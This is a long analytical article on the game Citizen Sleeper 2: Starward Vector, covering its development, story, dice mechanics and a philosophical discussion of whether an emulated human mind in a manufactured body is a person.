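# Citizen Sleeper 2: Starward Vector and the Personhood of an Emulated Mind

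## The first game and the making of the sequel, 2022 to 2024

*Citizen Sleeper 2: Starward Vector* is a science-fiction role-playing game that tells most of its story in prose. Gareth Damian Martin, who uses they/them pronouns, wrote and designed it at Jump Over the Age, a one-person London studio, and Fellow Traveller published it. It came out on 31 January 2025, the same day Microsoft's *Citizen Sleeper 2* (2025) announced its release.

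The player plays a Sleeper, a copy of a human mind running in a manufactured body. A company made the copy to work and treats it as property. The game's Steam page, *Citizen Sleeper 2 Starward Vector*, calls the Sleeper "an emulation of a human mind housed in an artificial body". Emulation means running a copy of one particular person's mind on a machine. The story depends on the difference between this and building an artificial mind from scratch, because the law in its world allows emulation and forbids artificial minds.

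Damian Martin released *Citizen Sleeper* in May 2022. The sequel keeps its premise but follows a new Sleeper in a new setting, the asteroid settlements of the Starward Belt.

### How a Sleeper comes to exist

Companies in the game's world have plenty of work for thinking machines but cannot legally build them. PC Gamer's *I played Citizen Sleeper 2* describes the Sleeper as a "legal workaround" in which the company uploads an existing mind. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the ban on artificial minds does not cover Sleepers because their consciousness is officially human.

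The company therefore needs somebody to copy. That living human is the original, and the agreement that lets the company make the copy and put it to work is the emulation contract. Damian Martin described the bargain before the first game came out, in PC Gamer's *Like most great sci-fi, Citizen Sleeper has something to say*. You sign up, the company copies you, and the copy works in an artificial body while you sleep. Its labour clears your debts and earns you money besides. You feel none of it, and one day you wake with the debt gone and "money in your pocket and walk out". (The original does the sleeping, though the name goes to the copy.)

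Other accounts of the bargain don't all match this one. In Michigan Public's *How the gig economy inspired a cyberpunk video game*, the original has sold their flesh-and-blood body to the company. TechRadar's *Citizen Sleeper 2* mentions a tremendous debt to a corporation but no payment. In Vice's *'Citizen Sleeper' Is a Game About Finding Home in a World That Hates You*, servitude for the copy means a happier life for the original, which fits either debt relief or payment. The two are compatible, since the original gets both in Damian Martin's version. The sale of the body is harder to reconcile with that version, because a person who had sold their body could hardly get up and leave in it. It may be a loose paraphrase of something Damian Martin does say. In a later interview, *The making of Citizen Sleeper with its creator*, they say that the original "sold themselves" and so did a "horrible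 moral thing" to the copy, which has had to live with the result.

The author's own description deserves the most weight on how the scheme works, but it covers the scheme in general, not this Sleeper's case. According to TV Tropes, the first game never clearly explains why the hero's original agreed. The passage from the game's introduction quoted in *The making of Citizen Sleeper with its creator* does not explain it either. It concerns the memory of "what it felt like to be real, to be a person" and does not mention money.

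It is also unclear whether the copy had any prospect of release. In TV Tropes' summary, the Sleeper did menial labour at a mining site until they realised that Essen-Arp, the company that makes Sleepers, had rigged the contract and would never let them go. That suggests somebody had led them to expect release. Damian Martin's description of the copy to PC Gamer as "a dead end of a life, meant to be deleted" includes no such prospect. Both accounts could be true if Essen-Arp lied to its workers.

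The copy is already owned when it wakes. PC Gamer reports that the law treats Sleepers as copies and corporate property, and Slant Magazine's *Citizen Sleeper Review* also describes them as having no rights. This benefits Essen-Arp, because a Sleeper's mind counts as human enough to escape the ban on artificial minds but not human enough to make the Sleeper a legal person. These accounts don't explain how one legal system holds both positions. Perhaps nobody in the game's world has had a reason to ask, since only the Sleepers lose by the arrangement and they have no standing to complain.

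Most of the original's memories do not survive the copying. TV Tropes notes that the Sleeper cannot tell whether this is an accident of the process or a way of keeping new property docile. The Sleeper's new body, called a frame, is manufactured from metal and synthetic muscle. It can taste, smell and feel pain. Vice explains that a frame has to work much as a human body does, because anything less would put too much strain on the mind inside.

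Essen-Arp protects its investment in two ways. The frame contains a tracker that bounty hunters can follow, and it is designed to decay without regular doses of a drug called Stabilizer, so a Sleeper who runs away still depends on whoever can supply the drug. Sources differ on why the frame needs it. According to Vice, the human mind rejects the unfamiliar body as a patient's body rejects a transplanted organ, and Stabilizer restores the connection between them. Kowatek's *Citizen Sleeper 2 asks how we stay human in a hopeless future*, a blog's repost of an interview with Damian Martin, instead describes the frame rejecting its own biosynthetic organs. TV Tropes gives the same explanation and compares Stabilizer to an immunosuppressant.

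### The story of the 2022 game

The first game begins after its hero, a Sleeper, has escaped from an Essen-Arp facility by stowing away on a freighter. Ten Sleepers had planned to escape together, but only the hero succeeded. The hero arrives at Erlin's Eye, a worn-out space station. Its corporate owner collapsed decades ago, and a trade union and a criminal gang now share control of it. A scrap merchant named Dragos gives the Sleeper some work and an empty shipping container to sleep in.

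After that the player decides whom to help. Each day of play is a cycle. The player rolls dice at the start and spends them on tasks, and the frame deteriorates a little every cycle. Sabine, a doctor who works for the gang, sells Stabilizer at a very high price and turns out to be a former Essen-Arp employee who opposed the Sleeper project. Feng, a security specialist, can disable the tracker. If he doesn't do it in time, a mercenary comes to retrieve the Sleeper.

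In several of the endings, the Sleeper leaves the station on a colony ship or with a crew. In another, an artificial intelligence called the Gardener offers to absorb the Sleeper's mind permanently into a network of plants and fungi, leaving the body behind. Vice's reviewer declined and kept the failing body because it was "that body which bore this me". Three free episodes, released between July 2022 and March 2023, added a story about a flotilla of refugees arriving at the station.

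### What Damian Martin was writing about

Damian Martin told Vice that they thought of the Sleeper's decaying artificial body early, when the game "was just an idea about debt-slavery and precarity". They had spent years in London on zero-hours contracts, which let British employers call on workers whenever they like without promising them any work. Damian Martin handed out flyers at Piccadilly Circus and stood watch in bars and museums. Michigan Public reports that they also tested games for SEGA, where hours of looking at different kinds of 3D temporarily damaged their eyes.

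Damian Martin's most frequent example is the Uber driver who rents a car from Uber and pays for it out of the fares, and so owes money to the company that pays them. An escaped Sleeper's need for Stabilizer is close to this, with a body in place of the car. Damian Martin told Vice that the step from car to body was "a natural leap" and that, in retrospect, it had probably come from their own depersonalisation, depression and gender dysphoria.

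In *Bodies and Long-Term Harm*, an A.V. Club interview from shortly before the sequel's release, they said they had been out of gig work for five or six years when they made the first game. They said the game was also shaped by their reading, including Anna Tsing's *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, an anthropologist's study of life in places that capitalism has used up and left.

Damian Martin, who is non-binary, told Michigan Public that the Sleeper grew partly out of thinking about "how bodies are legislated" and how states give citizenship to some people and take it from others. Speaking to PC Gamer, they mentioned refugees' children born without a nationality and laws that restrict trans people's access to healthcare. Martin said the game was meant to explore the conditions and logic that a system like Essen-Arp's would produce, and was "not meant to be a metaphor for these experiences".

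Although the games explore ideas about copied minds, Damian Martin told The A.V. Club that it had always seemed strange to be writing about a robot "when I really don't care about AI". While making the sequel, they realized that they had been writing about "an alienated subject with an alienated body", and that using a robot gave them permission to do so. People rarely talk about bodily experiences such as an odd pain in the foot, Damian Martin's own example, but a character whose body belongs to someone else can hardly avoid them.

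That remark rules out the idea that Damian Martin set out to argue that machines can be people. In the same interview they dismiss "is a robot a human?" as one of the "Asimov questions", after the science-fiction writer. But personhood was on their mind from the beginning. The first game's Steam page advertises "ideas of precarity, personhood and freedom", and the examples they gave PC Gamer are about who gets to count as a person and who decides. They also told The A.V. Club that as a teenager they were strongly drawn to Alastair Reynolds's novels, in which humans clone themselves fifty times over and scatter the copies across space, and they asked of those books "How are they people". Their indifference therefore seems to be to artificial intelligence in particular, since they had long been interested in what makes a copied human a person and what it is like to be one.

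Damian Martin later argued against building game studios around generative AI, as Garratt (2025) reports in *Citizen Sleeper's Gareth Damian Martin*. That argument is about how people should make games and has no bearing on the Sleeper's standing.

### Surgery, scars and the second Sleeper

Damian Martin began the sequel knowing what the robot was for, and he made its body central to the design. The new Sleeper has already tried to break free of the drug Stabilizer through a reboot, a procedure meant to release the frame from outside control. According to GameSpot, the process rewrites part of the Sleeper's programming. Somebody interrupts the reboot, and the Sleeper no longer needs the drug but has lost their memory. They go on the run from a gang boss called Laine with a friend they can't remember.

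In Destructoid's *Citizen Sleeper 2 interview*, Damian Martin distinguished the declining body of the first game's hero from the malfunctioning body of the sequel's. Decline is predictable, because you know you will be slightly worse tomorrow, while a malfunction may or may not come and becomes more likely the harder you push.

Damian Martin's experience of surgery inspired the opening scene, in which the Sleeper wakes halfway through the reboot, but accounts differ on which operation it was. Dominguez (2024), in *Stress will tear you apart in Citizen Sleeper 2*, writes that the inspiration was an operation Damian Martin had twice before starting on the sequel, because the first attempt failed. Damian Martin told The A.V. Club that it was a surgery "four or five years ago", and that having surgery twice more "through development" sharpened the connection. The direct quotation is the better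 evidence, and Dominguez may have conflated the separate occasions. The two accounts agree that the waking was what mattered to Damian Martin. Coming round from surgery had felt different from waking from sleep, and they started writing the game from that difference.

Damian Martin also wanted the damage to last. They told The A.V. Club that games are poor at long-term harm because "game bodies don't have permanent marks, generally, they only have temporary ones". The first game partly shared this weakness, since a competent player could eventually earn enough to stop worrying about Stabilizer. Damian Martin says in the Kowatek interview that they planned it that way because they feared a harsher game would drive players away before winning them over. Now that they had an audience, they could make the sequel harsher. Its dice represent the Sleeper's body and pick up what Damian Martin calls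 "little scratches and nicks" in Michigan Public's *This indie sci-fi game is a lesson in resilience and resistance* (2025). The dice break and are repaired many times, and the marks are still visible at the end of the game.

Illness was one of several influences on the sequel. Damian Martin told Carter, in *Flatmates in Space*, that they had come up with "a robot that falls apart" because people are always falling apart too, and the sequel extends that concern to characters with ordinary human bodies. It also gives the Sleeper a ship and a crew, in the manner of television series such as *Firefly* and *Cowboy Bebop*. Damian Martin's own household was another influence. Most of their friends could no longer afford London, and the house had become a place where people came to stay. Some of them helped with childcare and became something like family.

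Damian Martin announced the sequel in June 2023, three months after the last free episode. Before its release, they published the *Helion Dispatches*, a monthly serial in their Substack newsletter that bridges the two games. It is about a pirate radio station that monitors the corporations of the Helion system, where Erlin's Eye is. Guillaume Singelin returned from the first game to draw the characters, and Amos Roddy returned to write the music. Damian Martin made the rest of the art, as they explain in Creative Bloq's *Game development is more accessible than ever*.

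The Punished Backlog's *Citizen Sleeper 2 Starward Vector review* puts the sequel's text at more than 250,000 words, about three times the length of a typical bestselling novel. The Kowatek interview gives roughly the same figure, nearly double the first game's script, after almost two years of work. Damian Martin admitted in the interview that they had begun writing without knowing how the story would end.

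## Who owns the Sleeper: the flight from Laine

Before *Starward Vector* begins, its Sleeper escaped the company that made them and soon fell under the control of a criminal gang and its leader, Laine, according to the game's Steam page. *Edge* magazine's review, carried on Magzter, sets the opening a few years after that first escape. During those years, Laine kept the Sleeper obedient by controlling their supply of Stabilizer.

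The dependence that Essen-Arp designed worked as well for Laine as it had for the company. Nothing suggests that Laine ever bought the Sleeper. The A.V. Club's review describes him as a gangster trying to seize ownership of their body, and "seize" seems the right word. If the law treats Sleepers as company property, then Laine has wronged Essen-Arp rather than the Sleeper, who is stolen goods. The company's title doesn't protect the Sleeper from Laine, and it remains in force even if they escape him. The PlayStation store page describes them as on the run from both Laine and Essen-Arp.

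### The reboot and the link

The reboot was supposed to remove the parts of the Sleeper's system that relied on Stabilizer, and it did so before Laine interrupted it. The Sleeper lost their memory but no longer needed the drug. According to the Kowatek interview, this Sleeper's tracker no longer works either, so they are free of both the drug and the tracker that bound the first game's hero.

Serafin, the friend the Sleeper can't remember, got them away from Laine. Reviews muddle the order of events, but the publisher's text places the escape from Essen-Arp earlier, and TechRadar credits Serafin with helping to break the Sleeper's servitude under Laine. In Aleks Franiczek's RPGFan review (2025), Serafin is also a captive, and the two flee in a stolen ship, the Rig. In Arab News' *‘Citizen Sleeper 2’ is narrative gaming at its best* (2025), the Sleeper gets free of Stabilizer before falling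 into Laine's hands. That order can't be right if Laine used the drug to hold them.

Franiczek also calls the procedure an experiment done without the Sleeper's consent, while the publisher calls it the Sleeper's own bid for freedom. He has most likely confused it with something Laine did to the Sleeper. According to an unsigned article on Jovixie, a site that reposts game guides, Laine altered the Sleeper's inner workings to link them to himself. He can feel their presence and affect their body from wherever he is. James O'Connor, who interviewed Damian Martin for Super Jump Magazine before release, describes a backdoor into the Sleeper's mind that Laine uses for tracking. Laine must have made this alteration by the time he interrupted the reboot, because the Sleeper has been out of his reach ever since.

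So the reboot removed one of Laine's holds on the Sleeper but left a worse one in place. Stabilizer worked only because the Sleeper had to come back for the next dose, while the link lets Laine come to them. Essen-Arp's tracker revealed only a location, but Rowe's review on the blog Willa Writes describes Laine repeatedly invading the Sleeper's thoughts, sometimes stopping the player's progress altogether. The Jovixie article leaves open how Laine got the technology and whether it would work on every Sleeper.

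The chase starts at Hexport, a small station where the Rig needs new feed lines before it can go anywhere. A man called Karsten will trade them for a data core from an old site. A stranger named Juni asks to come along, then asks to keep the core, and the player has to decide who gets it while Laine is approaching. Around the time the Rig gets out, somebody destroys Hexport. On a later job, the crew trace the attack to an outfit called SenetStat and have to work out what, if anything, they can do about it. Damian Martin told Michigan Public (2025) that the game unfolds "on the shores of war", and for most of it the Sleeper has more urgent concerns than who is winning.

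From then on the player can never settle. PCGamesN's *Citizen Sleeper 2 review* describes Laine's approach as a countdown that hangs over the end of each cycle, which the player can delay only by keeping the ship fuelled and moving. Fuel costs money, and earning money takes cycles of work. The countdown pauses during a job, a mission that lasts several days, but jobs carry their own dangers for the Sleeper.

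### Playing a damaged frame

The Sleeper has five dice each cycle. A six always gives a good result, a five may give only a neutral one, and a three may fail. The Sleeper's skills adjust these numbers, adding up to one or subtracting up to two, according to Jovixie's guide to the dice. A five therefore counts as a six on a task the Sleeper is good at, and a six as a four on one they are bad at. Each of the three types of Sleeper has one skill they can never learn.

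Damage comes through stress, which runs up to ten. Failed actions add to it, and so does going hungry, and so does the "push", an ability that improves the dice at a price. Damian Martin explained the next step to Super Jump. At two stress, every die that rolls a one takes a hit. At four stress a one or a two will do it, at six a three as well, "and so on". Three hits break a die. If stress stays where it is and the pattern continues to the top of the scale, the arithmetic comes out like this:

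| Stress | Rolls that damage a die | Chance of a hit, per die per cycle | Average cycles until a die breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 18 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | 33% | 9 |
| 6 | 1 to 3 | 50% | 6 |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 67% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 to 5 | 83% | 3.6 |

These thresholds come from an unfinished build, and difficulty settings alter how much stress a Sleeper can take. But Franiczek also found in the finished game that every two points of stress brought a penalty. A low roll, such as a one, was always poor to work with, and under stress it now also brings that die closer to breaking.

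Rest helps, but it uses dice too, according to the rules text reproduced by Magic Game World. The Sleeper can rest only on the Rig, while in port, and with dice that might have earned money for fuel. Damian Martin told Super Jump that people under physical stress have to "pre-emptively rest" and that "we're not always in the position to do these things". They called the dice a "crisis system", in which a player who pushes their luck and loses can quickly enter a death spiral.

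Broken dice can't be repaired until Bliss, a ship's mechanic from the first game, joins the crew and sets up a workshop. Bliss came out as non-binary between the two games, and Damian Martin wanted some solidarity between Bliss and the Sleeper, as two people living in bodies that feel unfamiliar. According to The Escapist's *How to Repair Dice in Citizen Sleeper 2*, repairing one die takes either two scrap components or one rare component. Scrap is much easier to find, but using it adds more to the Sleeper's glitch, a meter that raises the odds of rolling a glitched die next cycle.

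Glitch comes from repairing broken dice and from encounters with Laine, but many people have been confused about its source. The Escapist's review of the game blames stress, which is only indirectly responsible because it breaks the dice that then need repair. Better evidence comes from the publisher's bug-reporting thread on Steam's discussion board, where a player complained on release day of rolling two glitched dice when the meter stood at one, and then another when it stood at zero. Someone using the studio's account, presumably Damian Martin because it is a one-person studio, replied that rolling a glitched die immediately uses up a level of glitch, so the meter shows only what is left. The reply also said the player was gaining glitch "from encounters with Laine, not at random". The player first gains it at the end of the escape from Hexport, at a moment the studio admitted was easy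 to miss.

The player stayed unconvinced, and their complaint was fair as a criticism of how clearly the game explains itself. But the confusion is apt, because they had mistaken Laine's interference in their dice for a software fault.

A glitched die ignores the Sleeper's skills and gives the best result 20% of the time and a bad one the other 80%. If the Sleeper can use only glitched dice, the chance of at least one success is 20% with one die, 36% with two and 48.8% with three. A single six would guarantee success, and a five would at worst give a neutral result. On average it takes five glitched dice to get one success, which is every die the Sleeper has in a cycle, and on a risky task each failure can add stress.

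Glitched dice have one good use. GamingTrend points out that on a task the Sleeper is bad at, a glitched die's 20% chance of success may be better than the odds with any of their ordinary dice. Damian Martin had something like this in mind and described the glitched die as a dare to the player.

The consequences of broken dice depend on the difficulty setting. On Safe, broken dice still work but count as ones, and the Sleeper can't die. On Risky, a Sleeper whose dice all break dies and comes back with a permanent glitch. On Dangerous, that death ends the game. Within a few hours, PCGamesN's reviewer had one working die left, with a permanent glitch on it, and Laine had almost reached the Sleeper. The reviewer chose to start again. Unlike the Sleeper, though, the player can choose whether to risk permanent death. Bonus Action notes that players can lower the difficulty at any time and lose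 only an achievement.

The dice convey the failing frame better than they convey ownership. Someone with a chronic illness and no master would recognise most of these rules, which would probably please Damian Martin. Laine's countdown and the glitch he leaves behind do convey ownership, because through them the player loses something to a particular person who thinks he is entitled to it.

### Others who can't leave

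Like the Sleeper, Serafin's sister Tala is being kept in place by somebody. She ran a bar in the first game, then left Erlin's Eye to look for her brother and got stuck at Wellspring, a settlement of ice miners. The player can get her out either by working for a man called Kirk or by bargaining with a group called the Lotics, who want a debris field cleared in return. NoobFeed lists these as separate jobs. Jovixie's guide describes Serafin losing his composure as the Lotics job goes on, until Tala and Kirk ask the crew to stop and the player has to choose.

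Tala, like the Sleeper, needs other people's permission to leave. In Tala's case they will name a price, and the Sleeper can pay it in labour. This oddly echoes the emulation contract, because the Sleeper is again working so that a human can walk away, but this time the Sleeper has agreed to it.

Once Tala has left, her situation no longer resembles the Sleeper's. She has no link in her head and no manufacturer with a claim to her, and she can be free without anyone rewriting part of her mind. The same is true of Serafin, who was also Laine's captive. If he had left on his own, Laine would have had to search for him by ordinary means.

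The terms the Wellspring miners work under are less clear, but the Belt's other stations suggest how such places hold on to people. At the Far Spindle, a man named Malik needs ice to supply the station with water, and his quarrel with the administrators gets worse without it. Franiczek mentions a settlement whose workers are in such trouble that supplies cost extra there. People who depend on someone else for water or food are in something like the Sleeper's position when Laine had the only Stabilizer. But the Sleeper's need was designed, while employers in the Belt can only exploit needs their workers already have.

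A closer comparison is Flint, another runaway Sleeper, whom the crew meet among refugees on the station of Olivera. Essen-Arp has sent a Sleeper to hunt him, using one piece of its property to recover another. The company's title to the player's own Sleeper is also still good, and Flint's case shows that it is willing to send someone to enforce it. Without that example, the player's Sleeper, who has lost the tracker and the drug, might suppose that the company had lost interest.

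### Darkside and after

Running only delays Laine, so the Sleeper also tries to find out what is wrong with them. The search takes them through Flotsam, a station built from wreckage, to Helion Gate, another station, and one glitched die is repaired along the way. Later the crew go to Darkside, Laine's home station.

According to Jovixie's guide to the Darkside job, the Sleeper arrives with a contact named Marko and one other crew member, and has to shut down the dockside surveillance because tension builds every cycle that it stays on. They then work their way to a cipher that opens an apartment in a district called the Rise. Marko vanishes partway through. Using the cipher exposes the Sleeper, who loses all their supplies and must survive two more cycles in hiding. The player can spend those cycles stealing food, going back for Marko, or waiting. The player can also leave Marko behind in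 the place the Sleeper has spent the whole game trying to escape.

In Nintendo Life's essay on the ending, the Sleeper escapes their "former master" and the pursuit is over. Neither the essay nor the guide describes a last meeting with Laine.

Then the frame starts to fail. Dice break and can no longer be repaired, rolls come out lower, and small tasks raise stress sharply. A job that used to take one die now takes several cycles. The writer tried to carry on with odd jobs and found that the Sleeper could hardly do them. The only remedy on offer is another reboot. Neither Essen-Arp nor Laine controls the Sleeper any longer, but the Sleeper still can't live as they like, because a company built their body for its own ends.

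## Is the Sleeper a person? The copy, the contract and the reboot

Nobody can own a person, so Essen-Arp's and Laine's claims to the Sleeper both depend on the Sleeper not being one. Damian Martin's games treat the Sleeper as a person. TV Tropes notes that in the first game, several characters treat Sleepers as expendable, and the player can insist more than once on being a person. According to Checkpoint Gaming's 2025 review of the sequel, the first game established that Sleepers are people, whatever their makers think. The review says that focusing on the question again would have been "superfluous", so *Starward Vector* asks what a person wants and needs.

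The Sleeper's insistence that it is a person isn't an argument, though, and the characters who disagree have the law behind them. Neither game seems to make a case for personhood strong enough to challenge the company's legal position. The games provide facts that could support one, but most of the reasoning comes from philosophers who weren't writing about Sleepers.

### Human to one law, property to another

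Treating a Sleeper as human under the ban on artificial minds and as property everywhere else is not quite a contradiction, because "human" can mean either that a mind came from a human being or that its bearer has a human being's legal rights. A statute could consistently ban minds that engineers design from scratch, exempt minds they copy from people, and reserve rights for those who were born.

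Real legislatures have passed laws close to Essen-Arp's position. *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), an essay defending the draft US Constitution that historians usually attribute to James Madison, presents a Southerner's case for viewing enslaved people "in the mixed character of persons and of property". The law punished an enslaved man for violence, as it would any responsible person, but also let his master sell him. Courts applied such laws for generations, so a court could administer Essen-Arp's position too.

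Whether a legislator could justify exempting copied human minds depends on the purpose of the ban. If lawmakers passed it because a sentient machine might suffer, the exemption makes no sense, since a copied human can suffer at least as surely as a designed mind. If they feared minds they couldn't predict or control, the exemption makes some sense, because a copy of a miner's mind is fairly familiar. In the first game, old security programs on Erlin's Eye hunt sentient AIs to delete them, which suggests that lawmakers acted out of fear rather than to protect AIs.

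But a legislator who permits Sleepers because their minds are so like ours has conceded most of the case for their personhood. Little besides birth and the body remains to justify treating them differently from humans. In *Citizen Sleeper*, a law student's essay on the first game, Parrish argues that existing law understands consciousness and humanity as requiring a body, so an uploaded mind would lose its protections on leaving one. Sleepers do have bodies, however. Essen-Arp can answer that it built them, but making a device that someone's life depends on, such as a pacemaker, doesn't give a company ownership of that person.

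Ray (2022), in *We are all posthuman*, would drop the test of humanity altogether. Ray reads the first game through Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto*, which rejects any firm boundary between human and machine, and finds the game's most radical element in its plants, data and other non-human life. This is a fair objection to the ban, but it doesn't settle the question of ownership, because a judge still has to decide whom a company may sell. The judge can decide that by asking who is a person rather than who is human, since the law already treats companies as persons, presumably including Essen-Arp.

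The company would quickly notice that the pacemaker comparison is weak because the Sleeper, unlike the patient, did not exist before the hardware. Essen-Arp's better argument is therefore about how the Sleeper came to exist, which involves the emulation contract.

### Who signed the emulation contract

The emulation contract could bind the Sleeper only if the Sleeper is the one who agreed to it.

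The Sleeper is probably not the same person as the human they were copied from. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves his own brain unharmed, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist. He finds it natural to say that the biological one is the original and the digital one is somebody else. A Sleeper has a weaker claim to being the original than digital Dave, who at least remembers being Dave. SUPERJUMP's *Citizen Sleeper* describes the first game's hero as having no connection to their former self. TV Tropes mentions scattered fragments of memory, but the Sleeper doesn't regard them as their own. Accounts differ on what happens to the original while the Sleeper works. The Punished Backlog says they are in a coma, and Nintendo Life says they are living comfortably on Earth. In both accounts, the original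 is still alive and separate from the Sleeper.

If the Sleeper is a new person, the original signed on somebody else's behalf. People do sign for others, as parents do for children, but only in the other person's interest, so nobody can pay off a debt by committing a stranger to work in a mine. Damian Martin, the game's author, also condemns the original's choice, and Parrish thinks the original condemned their copies to slavery in order to survive.

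If the copy is instead the same person as the original, then the original sold themselves. John Stuart Mill rejects such sales in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), writing that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". Mill wanted society to leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves because he valued their liberty. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the reason for respecting his choice.

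Essen-Arp could say that this doesn't apply, since the original wakes up free and solvent. But if the Sleeper *is* the original, then the original is also at the mine, and a Sleeper who stows away on a freighter is a party to the contract who has changed their mind. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any engagement that isn't about money. On that view, Essen-Arp might be able to sue its runaway for the price, but it couldn't send hunters.

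The company's best reply is to reject both descriptions. No Sleeper existed when the original signed, so nobody sold one. The company bought a recording. Parrish compares the sale to donating plasma, and a plasma donor hasn't sold a person. On this view, the company wronged no one, because running the recording in a frame produced a worker who would otherwise never have existed and who, on the whole, would rather exist.

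The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An act may seem to wrong someone who would never have lived without it. Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a case that closely resembles the emulation contract. A couple who had not planned to have children accept a slaveholder's money to produce a child who will be his slave. Kavka holds that the couple act wrongly even if the child's life is worth living, because they bring a rational being into existence merely as a means.

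Even someone who disagrees with Kavka can reject Essen-Arp's conclusion. The reply applies only to creating the Sleeper. Keeping them at work afterward is a separate act, done to someone who already exists and would still exist if the company let them leave. Similarly, parents who conceive a child for terrible reasons don't own the child. The plasma comparison also fails here because the Sleeper, unlike plasma, has tried to escape.

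### Who woke from the first reboot

The Sleeper of *Starward Vector* also has a problem unrelated to the original, because the interrupted reboot wiped their memory, or most of it according to the PC Gamer review carried on Magzter. Serafin still treats them as his friend, alluding to their shared past and dropping the subject when they can't remember it, while Laine still treats them as his property. Both men assume this is the same Sleeper they knew before the reboot. Bea, in *Citizen Sleeper 2 Is A Tense Tabletop-Inspired RPG With A Muddled Message*, disagrees and calls the Sleeper "very literally a new person".

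John Locke would have sided with Bea. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke argues that a person extends back in time only as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He concludes that someone who has permanently forgotten part of their life is the same man who lived it, but not the same person. By that standard, the friend Serafin knew is gone and a different person is using the frame.

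Rhianne Ward, reviewing the game on the blog There Is No Sleep, reports that the Sleeper has confusing flashes of somebody else's memories. Ward regards the original and the earlier Sleeper as dead "for all intents and purposes", though their spirits linger. If the flashes feel like someone else's memories, they don't extend the Sleeper's past on Locke's view. But if the Sleeper came to remember an event from the inside, as something they had done, Locke would have to count them as the person who did it. Copies make this a problem for his theory, because that person might be the original, who is still alive somewhere and remembers doing it too.

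Parfit's account does better because it doesn't demand a single answer. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. This continuity includes intentions, beliefs and character as well as memory, and it comes in degrees. The rebooted Sleeper still has language and working skills, and may have kept some of their old character, though Serafin is the only ally in a position to judge. On this view, part of Serafin's friend survived and a good deal didn't, and no deeper fact would settle whether this is really the same person. Rowe comes close to this reading. Rowe thinks the game presents identity as something in flux, and picks out Bliss as the best example, a mechanic who has also changed a great deal between the games but, unlike the Sleeper, remembers changing.

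Others think a person is a living body. Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) argues that each of us is an organism, which survives total amnesia as long as its vital functions continue. A frame of metal and synthetic muscle is hardly an animal, and Olson doesn't claim every possible person must be one. But if the same reasoning extends to frames, the Sleeper who woke is the same one who went under. Serafin and Laine both act as if they believe this.

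In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams gave the best reason to take the bodily view seriously. He imagines someone telling you that they will torture you tomorrow, and that you will have lost all your memories by then. Few people would find the second piece of news a relief. Williams takes this as a sign that we expect to feel the pain even without our memories.

The games themselves give some support to the opposite view. In the first one, the Gardener's offer makes sense only if a Sleeper can survive leaving the frame, and another character steals a ship's computer to house the mind of a Sleeper whose body is dying. Ward describes a less decisive scene from the sequel, in which returning characters greet the player's Sleeper as an old friend, then realise they have the wrong one but are kind anyway. They mistook one body for another, so their error doesn't show that bodies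 are unimportant.

Of these views, Parfit's fits the Sleeper best, because it accounts for what Serafin has lost without denying that he has anything left. None of the views helps Laine. If the Sleeper is a new person, Laine has never had any dealings with them, and if they are the same person as before the reboot, he is hunting a former captive. His case depends on there having been no person before the reboot either, and amnesia has no bearing on that.

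### Bliss and the second reboot

When the frame starts to fail near the end, Bliss performs the second reboot. Nintendo Life calls it "potentially personality-wiping", and the player can put it off for as long as they want. Before the reboot, the reviewer talked to each crewmate one last time, repainted the ship so that Serafin could keep flying it in style, and fed the cat once more.

As the Sleeper's surroundings fade, the player chooses a future for them to imagine and someone to share it with. The reviewer first picked a life beyond the Belt with Yu-Jin, a freelancer in the crew. At the confirmation prompt, they thought of Serafin, went back, and chose to keep travelling the Belt with him. Then somebody nearby presses a button, "one thing ends and something new begins", and the credits roll.

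On Locke's theory, the operation may repeat the problem with the emulation contract, even though this time the one who agrees appears to be the one who goes through with it. If the reboot wipes the Sleeper's memory again, a different person wakes up, and the Sleeper has consented on a stranger's behalf, just as the original did. But the original's copy woke in debt bondage, while this stranger would wake among friends with nobody collecting on them. The lack of consent therefore can't be all that was wrong with the contract, because the reboot may lack it in the same way and seems far less objectionable.

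Damian Martin never reveals whether the operation repairs the frame, or whether the Sleeper wakes with their recent memories, their old ones or none. The imagined future doesn't settle this, because it is only a hope, and the Sleeper might not remember it on waking. "Something new" could mean a new person, as Bea would see it, or a new stretch of the same life. In PC Gamer's *Citizen Sleeper 2 will likely be the last in the series*, Damian Martin calls the ending "the final word" and says they are happy with where they leave it.

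Parfit wrote that his own theory consoled him, and that death seemed less bad once he stopped believing in a deep fact about who survives. Nintendo Life's reviewer sobbed through the credits and again while telling their partner about them.

### Flint and the hunter

Flint is the other Sleeper the player comes to know. According to The Escapist's *How to Get & Recruit All Crew in Citizen Sleeper 2*, the crew look into his disappearance after their first visit to Olivera, then have a short time to prepare a trap for an enemy. A player who follows a character called Xander at the right moment can rescue Flint and, if the job succeeds, invite him aboard. Rowe counts another Sleeper's "journey of self-discovery" among the highlights of the story, though she found it underdeveloped, like much of the cast.

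The player's Sleeper has lost their memory and Laine has tampered with their head, so a sceptic might find their story sad but still think of them as a malfunctioning machine. Flint makes it harder to treat the player's Sleeper as a special case, because Flint has the same origin and legal status but a different life.

The hunter Essen-Arp sends after Flint is also a Sleeper, so if being an emulated human makes Flint a person, it makes the hunter one too. (Maywick, a mercenary in the first game, may be another Sleeper. TV Tropes suspects so because he bleeds black blood.) The hunter may have no more choice about the work than Flint had, in which case the crew are setting a trap for another of the company's captives. They can still defend Flint, as anyone may defend a friend against an attacker acting under duress, but they can't say that they are only breaking a machine.

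### What the word "you" takes for granted

All of this assumes that a Sleeper has experiences. LootLevelChill's review refers to a "very human consciousness" without comment, and it would be odd for a player to doubt this, because the Sleeper is "you" throughout the story. Damian Martin told Dominguez that the second person works rather like guided meditation. It briefly takes someone out of their own body, and a detail such as the feel of a fabric or the smell of the air convinces them that they are somewhere else.

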